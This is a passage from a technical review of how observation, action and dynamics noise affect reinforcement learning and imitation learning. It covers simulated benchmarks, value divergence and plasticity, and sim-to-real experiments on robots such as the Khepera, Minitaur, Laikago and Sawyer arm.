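The effect extended beyond random jumps. Agents trained against randomly moving ghosts did better against teleporting ghosts than agents trained against the teleporting ones. A similar change to the opposing paddle in Pong gave the same result by a smaller margin.

### A case in which training noise helped

Gu and colleagues, also using PPO, obtained the opposite result from Glossop and colleagues. On HalfCheetah, they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to the observations or to the actions. Some policies had this noise in both training and testing, and others only in testing. Scores dropped as the noise increased, and dropped faster for policies trained without it. The single-agent experiments used only three random seeds.

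Several differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement. A HalfCheetah episode does not end when the robot falls over, so a mistake slows the robot without ending the run. On the cart-pole, a few bad steps can end the episode, leaving the agent less useful experience to learn from. Gu and colleagues also trained for three million steps and used only two fairly low noise levels. HalfCheetah's actions lie between −1 and 1, so a standard deviation of 0.1 is 5 per cent of the full range. Glossop and colleagues raised the noise until all their policies failed. Training noise may well help at low levels and prevent learning at high ones.

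In another of Gu and colleagues' experiments, noise seemed to improve PCRPO, an algorithm that maximises reward while keeping a safety cost within a limit. On the Walker2d task, PCRPO scored higher with noise in its actions or measured cost than without noise. CRPO, a similar algorithm, quickly got worse under the same disturbances. With three seeds, it is difficult to tell how much of these differences is due to chance.

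Robust Gymnasium can also use a language model as an adversary, which receives the current observation and reward and returns an altered observation with noise between 0.2 and 0.8. This reduced PPO's score on a four-legged walking task more than random numbers drawn uniformly from the same range did. The random numbers have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of only 0.17, so they act mostly as a constant offset. The experiment therefore does not show how the language model compares with noise that averages zero.

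Some changes to the simulated world also made the task harder in general. In one experiment, gravity varied between episodes from normal (9.81 m/s²) to double (19.62 m/s²). OMPO, an algorithm designed for changing dynamics, scored much lower there than in an unchanging world without disturbances. But the robot's weight averaged 1.5 times normal, which would probably lower the score even if gravity never varied. A control run at a constant 14.7 m/s² would separate the effect of stronger gravity from that of varying gravity.

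### The price of variation

Varying the cart-pole's physical parameters between episodes worked much better than adding white noise. Glossop and colleagues trained PPO while drawing the pole's length and mass and the cart's mass from a narrow, medium or wide range at each reset. The standard pole length is 0.5, and the length ranges were 0.3 to 0.7, 0.1 to 1.0 and 0.1 to 3.0. The table shows root-mean-square errors, so lower is better.

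| Test | No variation | Narrow | Medium | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cart-pole | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Lengths and masses × 1.5 | 17.3 | 11.4 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Lengths and masses × 8 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| Noise on observations and actions | 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Random pushes on the pole | 20.6 | 10.0 | 2.3 | 1.5 |

The wide range raised the error on the standard cart-pole by about half, a small increase compared with the gains elsewhere. With lengths and masses 1.5 times the standard, the test machine is inside the medium and wide ranges, and the error almost disappears. With a factor of eight, the pole's length and the cart's mass are outside even the wide range, and a large error remains.

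This training included no sensor noise, yet it reduced the error under observation and action noise from 2.5 to 0.35. The 2.5 average has a standard deviation of 6.0, so a few failures probably account for most of it. One likely reason for the improvement is that a policy without memory has to find a single response that works for many different poles, and such a response also tolerates other errors. PPO failed to learn when the same observation noise was present during training, but the policy could handle that noise after training on varied machines with exact sensors.

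The benefit did not extend to the harder task of making a simulated drone follow a circle. PPO trained with varied parameters stopped improving early and never reached the low tracking error of ordinary PPO. In the robustness tests, it had no clear advantage except with very light drones. Glossop and colleagues suspect that the parameter ranges were badly chosen, a mistake that is easier to make when a task has more ways to fail.

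An engineer can also seek robustness without adding noise or variation. *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (May 2025) changes the objective to favour movements whose parts can be predicted from one another. In simulated robot tasks, the resulting policies moved in regular cycles and withstood noise and altered dynamics better than policies trained with the comparison methods. Similarly, Raffin and colleagues found that rhythmic oscillators lost much less speed on a real robot than a neural network with jerky commands.

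### Artificial noise in the test

In all these experiments, people chose the test noise in much the same way as the training noise. For example, a policy that scores well on the diagonal of a grid has learned to handle white noise of a certain strength, but it may not be able to handle a motor that responds 12 milliseconds late, sticks at low speed and weakens as the battery drains. If neither training nor testing includes these errors, a policy can do well in every cell of the grid and still fail on the real machine.

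Testing with a different kind of noise from the one used in training is more informative. A policy trained under white noise could be tested with a constant offset, a delay or a slowly drifting error with the same standard deviation. Glossop and colleagues used white noise on both the training and testing axes of their grids, so their results do not show whether training with it prepares a policy for other kinds of noise.

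Researchers can also train in a simple simulator and test in a more detailed one, as As and colleagues did with their simulated car. If the policy fails in the detailed simulator, it probably relied on an inaccuracy in the simple one. If it succeeds, it may still fail on a real machine, because the detailed simulator can include only the errors its designers knew about.

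## Simulation experiments on how noise disrupts learning

Noise can lower an agent's score by making the task itself harder, as wind does for a skilled archer, or by preventing the algorithm from learning a good policy even though one exists. Glossop and colleagues' cart-pole results suggest the second, because policies trained with exact sensors performed better with noisy sensors than policies trained with the noise.

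To separate the harm noise does during training from the harm it does during testing, an experimenter can train with noise and test without it. Any remaining loss comes from training. Some of this loss is not a failure, because caution that is right under noise slightly lowers performance without it. Alternatively, the experimenter can compare several learning methods at the same noise level. Since the task is the same for all of them, any gap between them must come from how they learn.

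### Scores during training and scores without noise

In *MDP Playground*, Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues (2019) trained agents in small artificial worlds with eight states, two of which end the episode. At a transition noise of 0.02, the world has a 2 per cent chance at each step of moving to a random wrong state. Even this little noise clearly lowered the training scores of all three algorithms they compared: DQN, Rainbow (an extended DQN) and A3C (which learns from several copies of the world at once). When they tested the trained agents in the same world without noise, the drop in scores was smaller.

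The two scores differ because even a perfect policy scores less in a noisy world. A wrong move has a two-in-seven chance of landing on a state that ends the episode. At a noise level of 0.02, noise alone ends an episode after about 175 steps on average, and the agent misses the reward it could have collected afterwards. The noise-free test removes these accidents and measures only what the agent has learned.

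A3C even did better in the noise-free test after training with transition noise. Rajan and colleagues suspect that it explores too little on its own, and that the random jumps took it to states it would not otherwise have reached. They also saw noise improve scores in some Atari games, where a little transition noise has nearly the same effect as an occasional random action. The benefit for A3C was clear only while reward noise stayed moderate.

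### How value estimates go wrong

These small worlds don't explain why noise sometimes prevents learning altogether. A likely place to look is the critic, the network that estimates how much reward will follow an action. In soft actor-critic (SAC), a second network, the actor, learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. The critic learns from stored experience by moving its estimate $Q(s, a)$ towards a target. Leaving out SAC's bonus for random behaviour, the target is

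$$y = r + \gamma \min\left(Q_1(s', a'),\, Q_2(s', a')\right)$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received and $a'$ is the action the actor would choose in the next state $s'$. SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate. Because the target contains the critics' own estimates, an error in one state can spread to others.

Taking the lower estimate counters a bias. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the highest of several noisy estimates is too high on average, even if the errors average zero. If two actions are both worth 10 points and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the higher estimate averages 10.56. With a discount factor of 0.99, this excess at every step would add up to about 56 points.

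Estimation errors can also mislead the agent without this bias. If one action is better by 0.5 points and the errors are as above, the worse action looks better 36 per cent of the time. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) argues that an agent that picks actions based on these estimates also collects less informative experience, which slows learning further.

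Sometimes the estimates grow without limit, which researchers call value divergence. In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) caused it without adding noise. They gave SAC 1,000 random samples from a task in which a simulated finger spins an object, then updated the networks up to 100,000 times without new data. Rewards lay between 0 and 1 and the discount factor was 0.99, so true values could not be much above 100. The estimates started out reasonable, then became extreme. The more updates SAC had made, the longer it took to start learning once new data arrived.

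Hussing and colleagues suspect that the critic first overestimates the value of an action missing from the data. The target passes this error on to actions that are in the data, and the optimiser's momentum, which keeps pushing the network in the direction of earlier updates, amplifies it. Forcing the actor to stay close to recorded actions made the divergence much smaller but did not eliminate it. Using the lower of two critics' estimates had not prevented the divergence.

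Other researchers blame a loss of plasticity, which is a decline in a network's ability to learn new targets. They argue that the network overfits its early, poor experience and then adapts badly to later experience. Hussing and colleagues question this because a network that had only overfitted its early data would still give correct values for that data, and theirs did not.

### Soft actor-critic on three simulated bodies

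Bordne and Biedenkapp examined how both problems interact with noise. They reasoned that zero-mean errors should cancel over many samples if all samples count equally. But when a network loses plasticity, early samples count more, and their errors may not cancel. Methods that preserve plasticity should then help more as noise increases.

The experiments trained SAC for one million steps on three tasks from the DeepMind Control suite, a standard set of simulated bodies. A two-legged walker and a four-legged robot had to run, and a humanoid had to walk. White Gaussian noise disturbed either every observation or every action. The experiments compared plain SAC with three variants, each with five random seeds. The first variant reset the actor, the critics and the optimiser every 200,000 steps, then relearned from the stored experience. The second used layer normalisation, which rescales the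 signals inside the network to stop them growing too large. The third combined the two.

To measure plasticity, Bordne and Biedenkapp paused at various points in training and gave the critic a new set of targets. Each target was the critic's current output plus a random offset between −1 and 1. They then trained the critic on these targets for a fixed number of steps and calculated

$$\text{plasticity} = \frac{L_{\text{before}} - L_{\text{after}}}{L_{\text{before}}}$$

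where $L$ is the mean squared error. If the error drops from 0.5 to 0.1, the plasticity is 0.8. Because the offsets always have the same size, the starting error also stays about the same, which makes measurements from different stages of training comparable. To detect divergence, they recorded the highest value estimate in each batch of training data.

| Task | Effect of the remedies under observation noise | Relation between plasticity and final score |
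|---|---|---|
| Walker, running | No improvement | Weakly negative, and noise raised plasticity |
| Four-legged robot, running | Largest improvement | Most failed runs had lost nearly all plasticity |
| Humanoid, walking | Improvement, but none at a noise level of 0.05 | Positive but weaker |

Averaged over the three tasks, resets alone did best at every level of observation noise, and their advantage over plain SAC grew with the noise. Adding layer normalisation to the resets made the results worse. Under action noise, resets still beat plain SAC, but their advantage did not grow with the noise, and resets with layer normalisation did better than resets alone. Bordne and Biedenkapp plot the scores and describe their order and trend, but do not quantify the gains.

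The growing advantage depends partly on how Bordne and Biedenkapp scaled the scores. At each noise level, they set a random agent's score to 0 and the best method's to 1, so the relative advantage can grow even if the difference in points does not. Suppose the random agent earns 20 points, and the best method earns 820 without noise but only 100 under heavy noise. A gap of 40 points between two methods is then 5 per cent of the scale without noise and 50 per cent under heavy noise. The researchers chose this scaling because they consider a given gap more important when little reward is achievable.

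On the four-legged robot, plain SAC's highest value estimates diverged dramatically under strong observation noise, and training did not recover. On the humanoid, the estimates did not diverge in this way, and the remedies made less difference. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that for SAC in noisy environments, keeping the value estimates stable matters more than preventing the network from overfitting early samples. They found that noise makes divergence more likely, whereas loss of plasticity alone tends to lower scores gradually.

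Tests with one, four and eight updates per step also count against overfitting as the main cause. If the networks were overfitting noisy samples, more updates should have done more harm as the noise increased, but this generally did not happen.

Plasticity dropped most early in training, and observation noise made the drop worse. With resets alone, the drop after each reset shrank until it was negligible. This might justify frequent resets early in training and fewer later, although Bordne and Biedenkapp did not test such a schedule.

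### What the resets leave unproved

A reset both restores plasticity and deletes diverged value estimates, so its success doesn't show which problem caused the failure. The plasticity measurement doesn't fully separate them either. When a critic's outputs have reached the thousands, their size alone may make it hard to fit offsets of at most 1. Bordne and Biedenkapp treat divergence as one possible cause of plasticity loss, and they say they did not directly verify that early samples count too much.

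On the walker, noise was associated with higher plasticity. The paper hypothesizes that noise made an easy task slightly harder and so kept the network from settling too early on a simple way of moving. It did not study how noise affects exploration.

The noise in these experiments was unrealistic. Every reading had the same noise level regardless of its natural range, and the action noise was deliberately much stronger than on a real machine. The simulated physics stayed exact, with no random delays or varying friction.

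### Sticky actions and categorical value learning

Atari experiments test milder action noise. With sticky actions at the usual 25 per cent probability, a new command is delayed by a third of a step on average, and by three steps or more only once in 64 times. Machado and colleagues wanted this noise to leave the games no harder for agents that do not rely on memorised sequences. Unlike with a fixed delay, the agent can replace a command before it takes effect. In Q\*bert, an agent about to jump off a pyramid can still cancel the move and will probably survive.

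Machado and colleagues tested DQN on five games with and without sticky actions, and its scores changed by less than 3 per cent on four of them. Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) found in *Dopamine* that sticky actions usually lowered the scores of both DQN and Rainbow, but Rainbow still outscored DQN.

However, sticky actions can change which learning method is better. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of training DQN's value estimates. Ordinary DQN predicts a single number and minimises the squared error. Categorical value learning divides the possible values into bins and trains the network to predict a probability for each bin. The paper's preferred version of this method spreads each target over about six neighbouring bins.

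Across 60 Atari games with sticky actions, the categorical version clearly outperformed ordinary DQN. Without sticky actions, the two did about equally well. One figure caption in the paper has this reversed, but the main text is clear, and Bordne and Biedenkapp read it the same way. Farebrother and colleagues think the squared error makes the network overfit noisy targets. When they added noise to the rewards in recorded games, ordinary DQN's performance also fell faster than the categorical version's.

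Noise explains only part of the categorical method's advantage. Most of the advantage also disappeared when Farebrother and colleagues trained on recorded games with a method that estimates the value of one fixed policy, so the constantly moving targets of ordinary training matter too. Still, an engineer who compares algorithms only in a noise-free simulator could miss a difference that appears once actions are unreliable. Farebrother and colleagues also expect the categorical method to help with action delays on real robots, but they did not test this.

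The choice of algorithm also matters for simulated robots. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) multiplies all observations by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2, drawn once per episode. MAGE, an algorithm whose critic learns both values and how they change with the action, lost much of its performance on two of the six robots. A related method that predicts a whole distribution of returns beat every competitor on three of them.

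### Errors in variables

The argument that zero-mean errors cancel works for noise in the targets a network learns, such as noisy rewards. It doesn't work for noise in the inputs, a problem that statisticians call errors in variables. Suppose the right action is proportional to an object's position, and a least-squares fit has to learn this relation from noisy position readings. Part of the variation in the readings is pure error and has nothing to do with the action, so the fitted response is too weak. If the positions have a variance of $\Sigma$ and the errors a variance of $s^2$, the response shrinks by the factor

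$$\frac{\Sigma}{\Sigma + s^2}$$

More data does not change the shrinkage factor. Shrinking is also the best response to such a noisy reading, so it is harmful mainly when the real sensor is less noisy than the simulated one.

If the learner also has a clean input that contains information about the position, it will rely on that input and discount the noisy reading further. Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, studied this effect in imitation learning, where a policy learns to copy recorded human actions, without reward or trial and error.

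The recordings came from two simulated tasks, placing a square nut on a peg and moving a can, with 200 human demonstrations each. Malili added Gaussian noise to the recorded object positions but left the robot's own readings exact. The demonstrators saw the true position and steered towards it, so the position of the gripper reveals roughly where the object is. If $V$ is the variance of the error in an estimate based on the clean inputs, the policy's response to the object reading should shrink to

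$$\alpha = \frac{V}{V + s^2}$$

times the response of a policy trained without noise. To measure $\alpha$, Malili shifted the observed object by 5 millimetres in each direction and compared how much the actions of the two policies changed.

The prediction failed when $V$ was estimated from the recordings. On the nut task, statistical models could infer the nut's position from the clean inputs with an error of about 30 millimetres. With that error and a reading noise of 12 millimetres, the formula gives an $\alpha$ of 0.86. The measured value was 0.23 for a diffusion policy, a type of network that generates actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. The formula would give 0.23 if the error were 6.5 millimetres. For an ordinary network trained on the same data, the measured value corresponded to an error of about 15 millimetres.

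Reducing the amount of data also lowered the ordinary network's $\alpha$, from 0.60 with 200 demonstrations to 0.36 with 50. According to Malili, a network trained on less data fits the training examples more closely than new ones, and so relies too heavily on the clean inputs.

Malili then measured $V$ from the policies trained at 12 millimetres and used it to predict $\alpha$ at other noise levels. The average error over ten predictions was 0.025, compared with 0.37 when $V$ came from the recordings. The formula therefore describes how the discount changes with noise, but an engineer has to train at least one noisy policy before using it. Other smooth curves through the same measured point might also have fitted.

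### White and correlated noise

In another test, the diffusion policy received one, two or four successive frames of the nut task, with either white noise or autoregressive noise with a correlation of 0.78 between successive steps. Both types of noise had a standard deviation of 12 millimetres. The table shows the predictions based on the recordings and the measured values of $\alpha$, averaged over all three directions.

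| Frames | White, predicted | White, measured | Correlated, predicted | Correlated, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.41 |

When the policy received four frames instead of one, its response to the readings rose by 0.30 under white noise but by only 0.13 under correlated noise, where averaging helps less. The type of noise in the simulator therefore affects how much a policy learns to rely on a short history of readings.

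The single-frame results are harder to explain. A policy that sees one frame cannot tell whether the noise is correlated, yet it discounted correlated noise less. Malili does not explain why.

### The cost when the policy drives the robot

When Malili let the policies control the simulated robot with a constant offset of 10 millimetres in the object reading, the gripper's aim shifted by more than expected from $\alpha$ in all 15 policies that qualified for the test. With an $\alpha$ of 0.25, the offset should shift a policy's estimate by only 2.5 millimetres, but in eight of the policies the aim shifted by the full 10 millimetres or close to it.

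The protection fails because the policy now determines the gripper's positions. In the recordings, the gripper moved towards the object's true position. Now it moves towards the policy's own estimate, so its position no longer provides independent evidence of where the object is. Until the gripper touches something, the policy cannot distinguish a constant offset from an object in a different place.

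Diffusion policies trained with noise were also less successful when tested with perfect readings. On the can task, success fell from 100 per cent for policies trained without noise to 88, 65 and 22 per cent for those trained with 6, 12 and 24 millimetres of noise. Even in tests with 12 millimetres of noise, no group of diffusion policies trained with noise did better on average than the policies trained without it. The policies trained with 12 millimetres should have had an advantage in those tests, so the noisy training itself did harm. On the nut task, however, noisy training improved the ordinary network's success rate by 17 to 30 percentage points. Each setting had only two training seeds.

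### From imitation to reinforcement learning

The regression argument should also apply to reinforcement learning, because a critic fits its estimates to the agent's observations. It should therefore give less weight to noisy readings and more to clean ones that correlate with them. This may matter in Bordne and Biedenkapp's experiments, where all readings had the same noise level. At a level of 0.05, a reading that naturally varies by 1 would keep 99.8 per cent of its weight in a simple linear fit, while one that varies by 0.05 would keep only half. Neither study tested this in reinforcement learning.

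The result for constant offsets also applies to agents that learn by trial and error, because it does not depend on how the policy learned. The misleading gripper position should be less of a problem for them. Such an agent drives the robot itself during training, so its gripper positions depend on its own noisy readings from the start. If it relies too much on the gripper position, it misses the object and loses reward.

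The problem could return when engineers combine the two methods. Chuang and colleagues did this by training one policy on exact positions and a second to imitate it from noisy observations. If the first policy controls the simulated robot while the second learns, the robot's movements reveal information that the second policy will not have on the real machine. Letting the second policy control the robot during training, while the first supplies the correct actions, would avoid this.

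## Robot experiments that vary the noise used in training

Real robots have errors that nobody chose, so tests on them show whether training noise prepares a policy for hardware that has not been fully described. These tests are slow and can break the robot, so most studies run only a few policies on one robot.

### No noise, measured noise and doubled noise

In 1995, Jakobi and colleagues compared three noise levels on the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across. Its eight infrared sensors detect nearby objects and can also measure light. The team recorded how the sensors and wheels responded, fitted equations to the recordings, and measured how much the real values varied. Their simulator added no noise, roughly Gaussian noise with the measured standard deviation, or the same noise with twice the standard deviation.

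The controllers were small neural networks. The team used artificial evolution instead of reinforcement learning, testing many networks and breeding new ones from those that scored well. One task was to drive around an arena without hitting obstacles, and the other was to drive towards a desk lamp. Five evolutionary runs for each task and noise level produced 30 controllers to try on the real robot. The researchers scored each one out of 10 for how closely its real behaviour matched its simulated behaviour, and out of 10 for its quality in simulation.

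| Average mark | No noise | Measured noise | Doubled noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance, match with reality | 6.2 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Obstacle avoidance, quality in simulation | 4.0 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| Light seeking, match with reality | 5.6 | 7.8 | 5.4 |
| Light seeking, quality in simulation | 6.4 | 6.8 | 5.8 |

Most controllers evolved without noise moved more erratically on the real robot than in simulation. Nine of the ten controllers evolved under doubled noise moved less erratically or responded less.

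The controller that relied on exact ninety-degree turns had evolved without noise. In simulation, these turns took the robot round the arena indefinitely and earned a high score, even though the controller was blind on one side. The real robot's turns varied slightly in angle, so it left the route and hit objects.

A light-seeking controller evolved under doubled noise failed on the real robot because the real robot had less noise than the simulation. The controller used one light sensor on each side, and each sensor drove the opposite wheel. When the robot faced the lamp, the light on both sensors was slightly too weak to turn the wheels. In simulation, noise occasionally pushed both readings over the threshold, and the robot moved forward. The real robot jittered from side to side, made little progress and sometimes backed into the rear wall. The controller scored 2 for how well its simulated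 behavior matched its real behavior.

Each condition had only five runs. Measured noise beat doubled noise by 1.2 points on obstacle avoidance, with a standard error of 0.7, and by 2.4 points on light seeking, with a standard error of 1.2. Neither gap is convincing alone, but their average of 1.8 points, with a standard error of 0.7, is harder to attribute to chance. However, Jakobi and colleagues gave the marks themselves, using subjective judgment, and do not report hiding from themselves which noise level each controller came from.

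The match score itself also favours realistic noise, because a robot that moves more smoothly than its simulated counterpart loses points even if it does the task well. One light seeker scored 10 for match but only 5 for quality. The experiment therefore shows which noise best predicts the robot's behaviour, but not which produces the most capable robot.

### The envelope of noise

Two years later, Jakobi argued that a simulator can be very inaccurate as long as controllers cannot rely on its errors. He called this the radical envelope-of-noise hypothesis. The engineer picks the few interactions the task requires, models them roughly, and varies them a little from trial to trial so that controllers learn to tolerate the inaccuracy. The engineer fills in everything else arbitrarily and varies it so much that any controller depending on it fails in some trials.

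In Jakobi's first test, a Khepera robot drove up a corridor, passed a light on one side, and had to turn towards that side at the end. The simulation did not include the junction. When the simulated robot reached the end of the corridor, the program moved it to the middle of a second corridor, facing the wall. This left a wall behind the robot where the real maze has an opening. Depending on the trial, sensors pointing at that false wall returned high, low or random values. The simulated corridors also varied in width from 13 to 23 centimetres. One evolved controller then turned the correct way in all 60 trials on the real robot, including 20 in a corridor 11 centimetres wide, narrower than any in the simulation.

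The second test used a camera that hung from a moving frame and behaved like a small wheeled robot. It had to approach a white triangle and avoid a white square while lamps flashed at different rates. Jakobi's simulator specified only that black walls stayed at 13 or below and white shapes at 14 or above on a brightness scale from 0 to 15. Within those ranges, the brightness flickered in some simulated trials, changed with the robot's direction in others, and stayed constant in the rest. The controller reached the triangle in 195 of 200 real trials. Earlier controllers, evolved on the real machine under steady light, had been about 80 per cent reliable and failed completely when the lamps flashed.

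These results seem to conflict with the poor results for doubled noise in 1995. Jakobi's explanation was that the doubled noise had a constant strength, so controllers could come to depend on it. This fits the light seeker that needed noise to move forward, but not the general drop in scores. Most of the other doubled-noise controllers were only smoother or less responsive on the real robot, which lowers the match score whether or not a controller depends on noise. In 1997, Jakobi judged controllers by whether they did the task, and by that standard the doubled-noise controllers might not have done worse.

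Jakobi did not compare constantly doubled noise with noise whose level changes from trial to trial, which would have tested his explanation. He also reports real trials for only one controller per task. The 60 and 200 trials show that these two controllers were reliable, but not how often the method produces a reliable one.

The two studies are consistent on noise within a trial. In the maze simulator, the random error in the infrared readings was roughly as large as in reality, and Jakobi exaggerated only the variation between trials. There is also a limit to how far that variation can be exaggerated. For the triangle task, he first reused the network design and evolutionary method of the earlier experiments, but repeated runs in his more varied simulator produced no reliable controller, and he had to replace both.

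Changing the simulation within an episode can work better for camera images. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports that redrawing visual factors such as the background and camera position in every frame, instead of once per episode, raised success on real robots by roughly 3 to 8 per cent. A policy only has to ignore the background, whereas it can benefit from adapting to a weak motor.

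### Sensors that err together

Both of Jakobi's studies gave every sensor independent noise. Meeden (1998), in *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality*, checked this assumption by placing two light sensors an inch apart and reading them once a second for a minute. Each sensor had its own circuit board and battery to rule out a common electrical cause. The correlation between the readings was 5 per cent with a lamp one foot away, 85 per cent with the lamp two feet away, and 98 per cent in a dim room with the overhead lights off.

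Meeden then split the simulated noise into a part shared by all the sensors and a part independent for each sensor. In the main comparison, one simulator used independent errors of up to 5 per cent. The other combined shared errors of up to 3 per cent with independent errors of up to 2 per cent, giving a correlation of about 0.7 between the sensors' errors. A Khepera robot had to keep turning in place and stay centred on a light, while the program knocked it off course every five steps. For each noise model, Meeden evolved controllers in simulation ten times, tested the best controller from each run on the real robot, continued evolution there, and tested again.

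Immediately after the transfer, performance dropped sharply under both noise models. The drop was smaller with correlated noise, but the difference was not statistically significant. After further evolution on the real robot, the controllers that had started with correlated noise scored 0.795 out of 1, and the others scored 0.763, a significant difference. With noise of up to 10 per cent, the two noise models performed similarly. The benefit appeared only after training on the real robot, so this is not evidence for better zero-shot transfer, where a policy runs on the real robot without further training.

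The two noise models differed in strength as well as correlation. Both have the same maximum error, but the correlated model adds a shared error to a separate one for each sensor. These rarely reach their limits together, so its standard deviation is about 28 per cent smaller. The shared error also largely cancels when a controller compares its left and right sensors, as this task requires, leaving about 60 per cent less noise in the comparison. Evolution also found its best controllers sooner with correlated noise, after 35 generations instead of 43. Some of the improvement may therefore come from weaker noise and an easier task.

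Meeden's rule that too much noise is better than too little came from earlier studies, including one by Jakobi and colleagues. The 1995 match scores give this rule little support, since doubled noise scored 0.6 points higher than no noise on one task and 0.2 points lower on the other.

### Better motors and delays first

Later experiments used deep reinforcement learning on larger robots. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real*, taught a Minitaur, a four-legged robot with eight motors, to trot and gallop. In their original simulator, commands and sensor readings arrived instantly, and because the motor model was idealised, the simulated robot learned only a slow walk. The real robot fell immediately.

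They built a new motor model that includes the battery voltage and a limit on how far torque rises with current. To measure latency, they sent a brief pulse to a motor and timed how long the movement took to appear in the sensor readings. The delay was 3 milliseconds for the low-level controller and typically 15 to 19 milliseconds for the computer that ran the policy.

They also made the policy more robust in two ways. First, they randomised ten quantities between episodes, including latency from 0 to 40 milliseconds, motor strength by 20 per cent either way, and the bias of the tilt readings by up to 0.05 radians. They used narrow ranges for quantities they had measured and wide ranges for those they had estimated, such as inertia. Second, they pushed the simulated robot in a random direction every 1.2 seconds, with a force of 130 to 220 newtons for 0.06 seconds.

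For each training condition, Tan and colleagues trained 100 trotting policies, chose the three with the highest simulated scores, and ran each three times on the real robot. Policies trained in the original simulator did poorly on the robot, whether or not training had included pushes. Policies trained with pushes in the improved simulator scored about as well on the robot as in simulation. Leaving out either the new motor model or the latency produced policies that did not work on the robot.

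He and Xu cite this project as evidence that randomised dynamics alone are not enough, but the real-robot comparison in the original simulator used pushes, not randomised parameters. Tan and colleagues found that the two had similar effects and reported them together, so the conclusion is reasonable, though the evidence is less direct. Choosing the top three of 100 may also have disadvantaged the original simulator, because the highest scores in a faulty simulator can come from exploiting its faults.

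Randomisation still helped once the simulator was accurate. The best results on the robot came from randomised training with only four readings: the body's roll and pitch, and how fast each was changing. All nine runs covered more than three metres and stayed upright for the full episode, about six seconds. Adding the eight motor angles raised scores in simulation but lowered them on the robot, so omitting a sensor can be an alternative to modelling its errors. In simulated tests, randomised training made scores steadier but lower on average, and Tan and colleagues advise using it only when necessary.

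### When randomisation is unnecessary

Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, went further and trained policies for a Laikago, another four-legged robot, without randomised dynamics. The policies made the real robot walk, trot and pace (move the legs on the same side together). The next section describes PACE, a method that fits simulators to recordings and also transfers policies to real robots without randomised dynamics.

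Xie and colleagues measured robustness by training three policies for each design and raising one disturbance at a time until the simulated robot fell. They repeated these tests on the real robot with only one trotting and one pacing policy, to protect the hardware. With the trotting policy, the robot carried an extra 10 kilograms and tolerated a latency of 16 milliseconds, close to the simulated averages of 9 kilograms and 17 milliseconds. With the pacing policy, it carried an extra 8 kilograms, far below the simulated average of 20.

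An earlier project with the same robot model needed additional adaptation on the real robot. To find out why, Xie and colleagues copied two of that project's design choices. They removed the body's velocity from the pacing policy's observations, and they made the trotting robot's joints four times stiffer. They trained both designs with and without randomised mass, inertia, joint stiffness and latency. The table shows the average limits in simulation.

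| Largest disturbance survived | Pacing without velocity | Same, randomised | Stiff trotting | Same, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra mass (kg) | 18 | 9 | 18 | 8 |
| Sideways push (N) | 22 | 13 | 18 | 12 |
| Latency (ms) | 12 | 38 | 17 | 41 |
| Uphill slope (degrees) | 4 | 4 | 10 | 12 |
| Downhill slope (degrees) | 7 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

Randomisation greatly increased tolerance of latency but halved tolerance of extra mass, even though training had varied the mass. The added latency tolerance did not help on this robot, whose delay is below 4 milliseconds. All four versions failed on the real robot.

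Xie and colleagues conclude that randomisation is neither necessary nor sufficient in some settings, and that too much of it does harm. Their evidence of harm is limited, because both designs in the table failed on the robot even without randomisation. For the trotting design that worked, the only drawback they report is a drop in top speed from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second, in simulation and on the robot.

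When Xie and colleagues varied only the latency, by up to 20 milliseconds, the highest latency the policy could handle rose from 17 to 32 milliseconds in simulation and on the real robot. This helps explain why their results differ from those of Tan and colleagues. The Minitaur's delay of 15 to 19 milliseconds is around the limit for Xie and colleagues' ordinary policies, while the Laikago's is far below it.

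Even without randomised dynamics, training included noise, because the policy explored by drawing its corrections to the joint angles from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of about 0.08 radians, or nearly five degrees. According to Xie and colleagues, the resulting variety of states allowed the robot to move sideways and turn, although they had never explicitly trained it to do so. Their result is therefore weak evidence about policies trained without any noise.

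### Random forces on a robot arm

Valassakis and colleagues compared random forces with domain randomisation on a real Sawyer arm. The arm had to bring its tip within 1 centimetre of a target, push a block to within 3 centimetres of a goal, or tilt a plate so that an object slid to within 2.3 centimetres of a goal. Each policy made seven attempts per goal, with three goals for reaching, three for pushing and one for sliding. The table shows how many attempts on the real arm succeeded for policies without memory.

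| Training | Reaching (of 21) | Pushing (of 21) | Sliding (of 7) | Object fell off plate (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No randomisation | 4 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Domain randomisation | 13 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Random forces | 18 | 17 | 1 | 4 |
| Random forces and observation noise | 15 | 8 | 0 | 1 |

Domain randomisation took several days to tune, including adjustments after the first real tests, while random forces took a few hours and needed none. The comparison therefore measures what each method achieves with limited effort, and domain randomisation might have done better with well-chosen parameter ranges.

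Much of the difference in pushing arose in simulation. The policy trained with domain randomisation succeeded in only 55 per cent of simulated attempts under its own training conditions, whereas the one trained with random forces succeeded in all of them. Apparently the algorithm could still learn the task when random forces were applied. On the real arm, the two policies' success rates fell by similar amounts, 22 and 19 percentage points respectively. In reaching, both policies had succeeded in nearly every simulated attempt, and their rates fell by 37 and 14 points, so the random forces did improve transfer to the real arm in that task.

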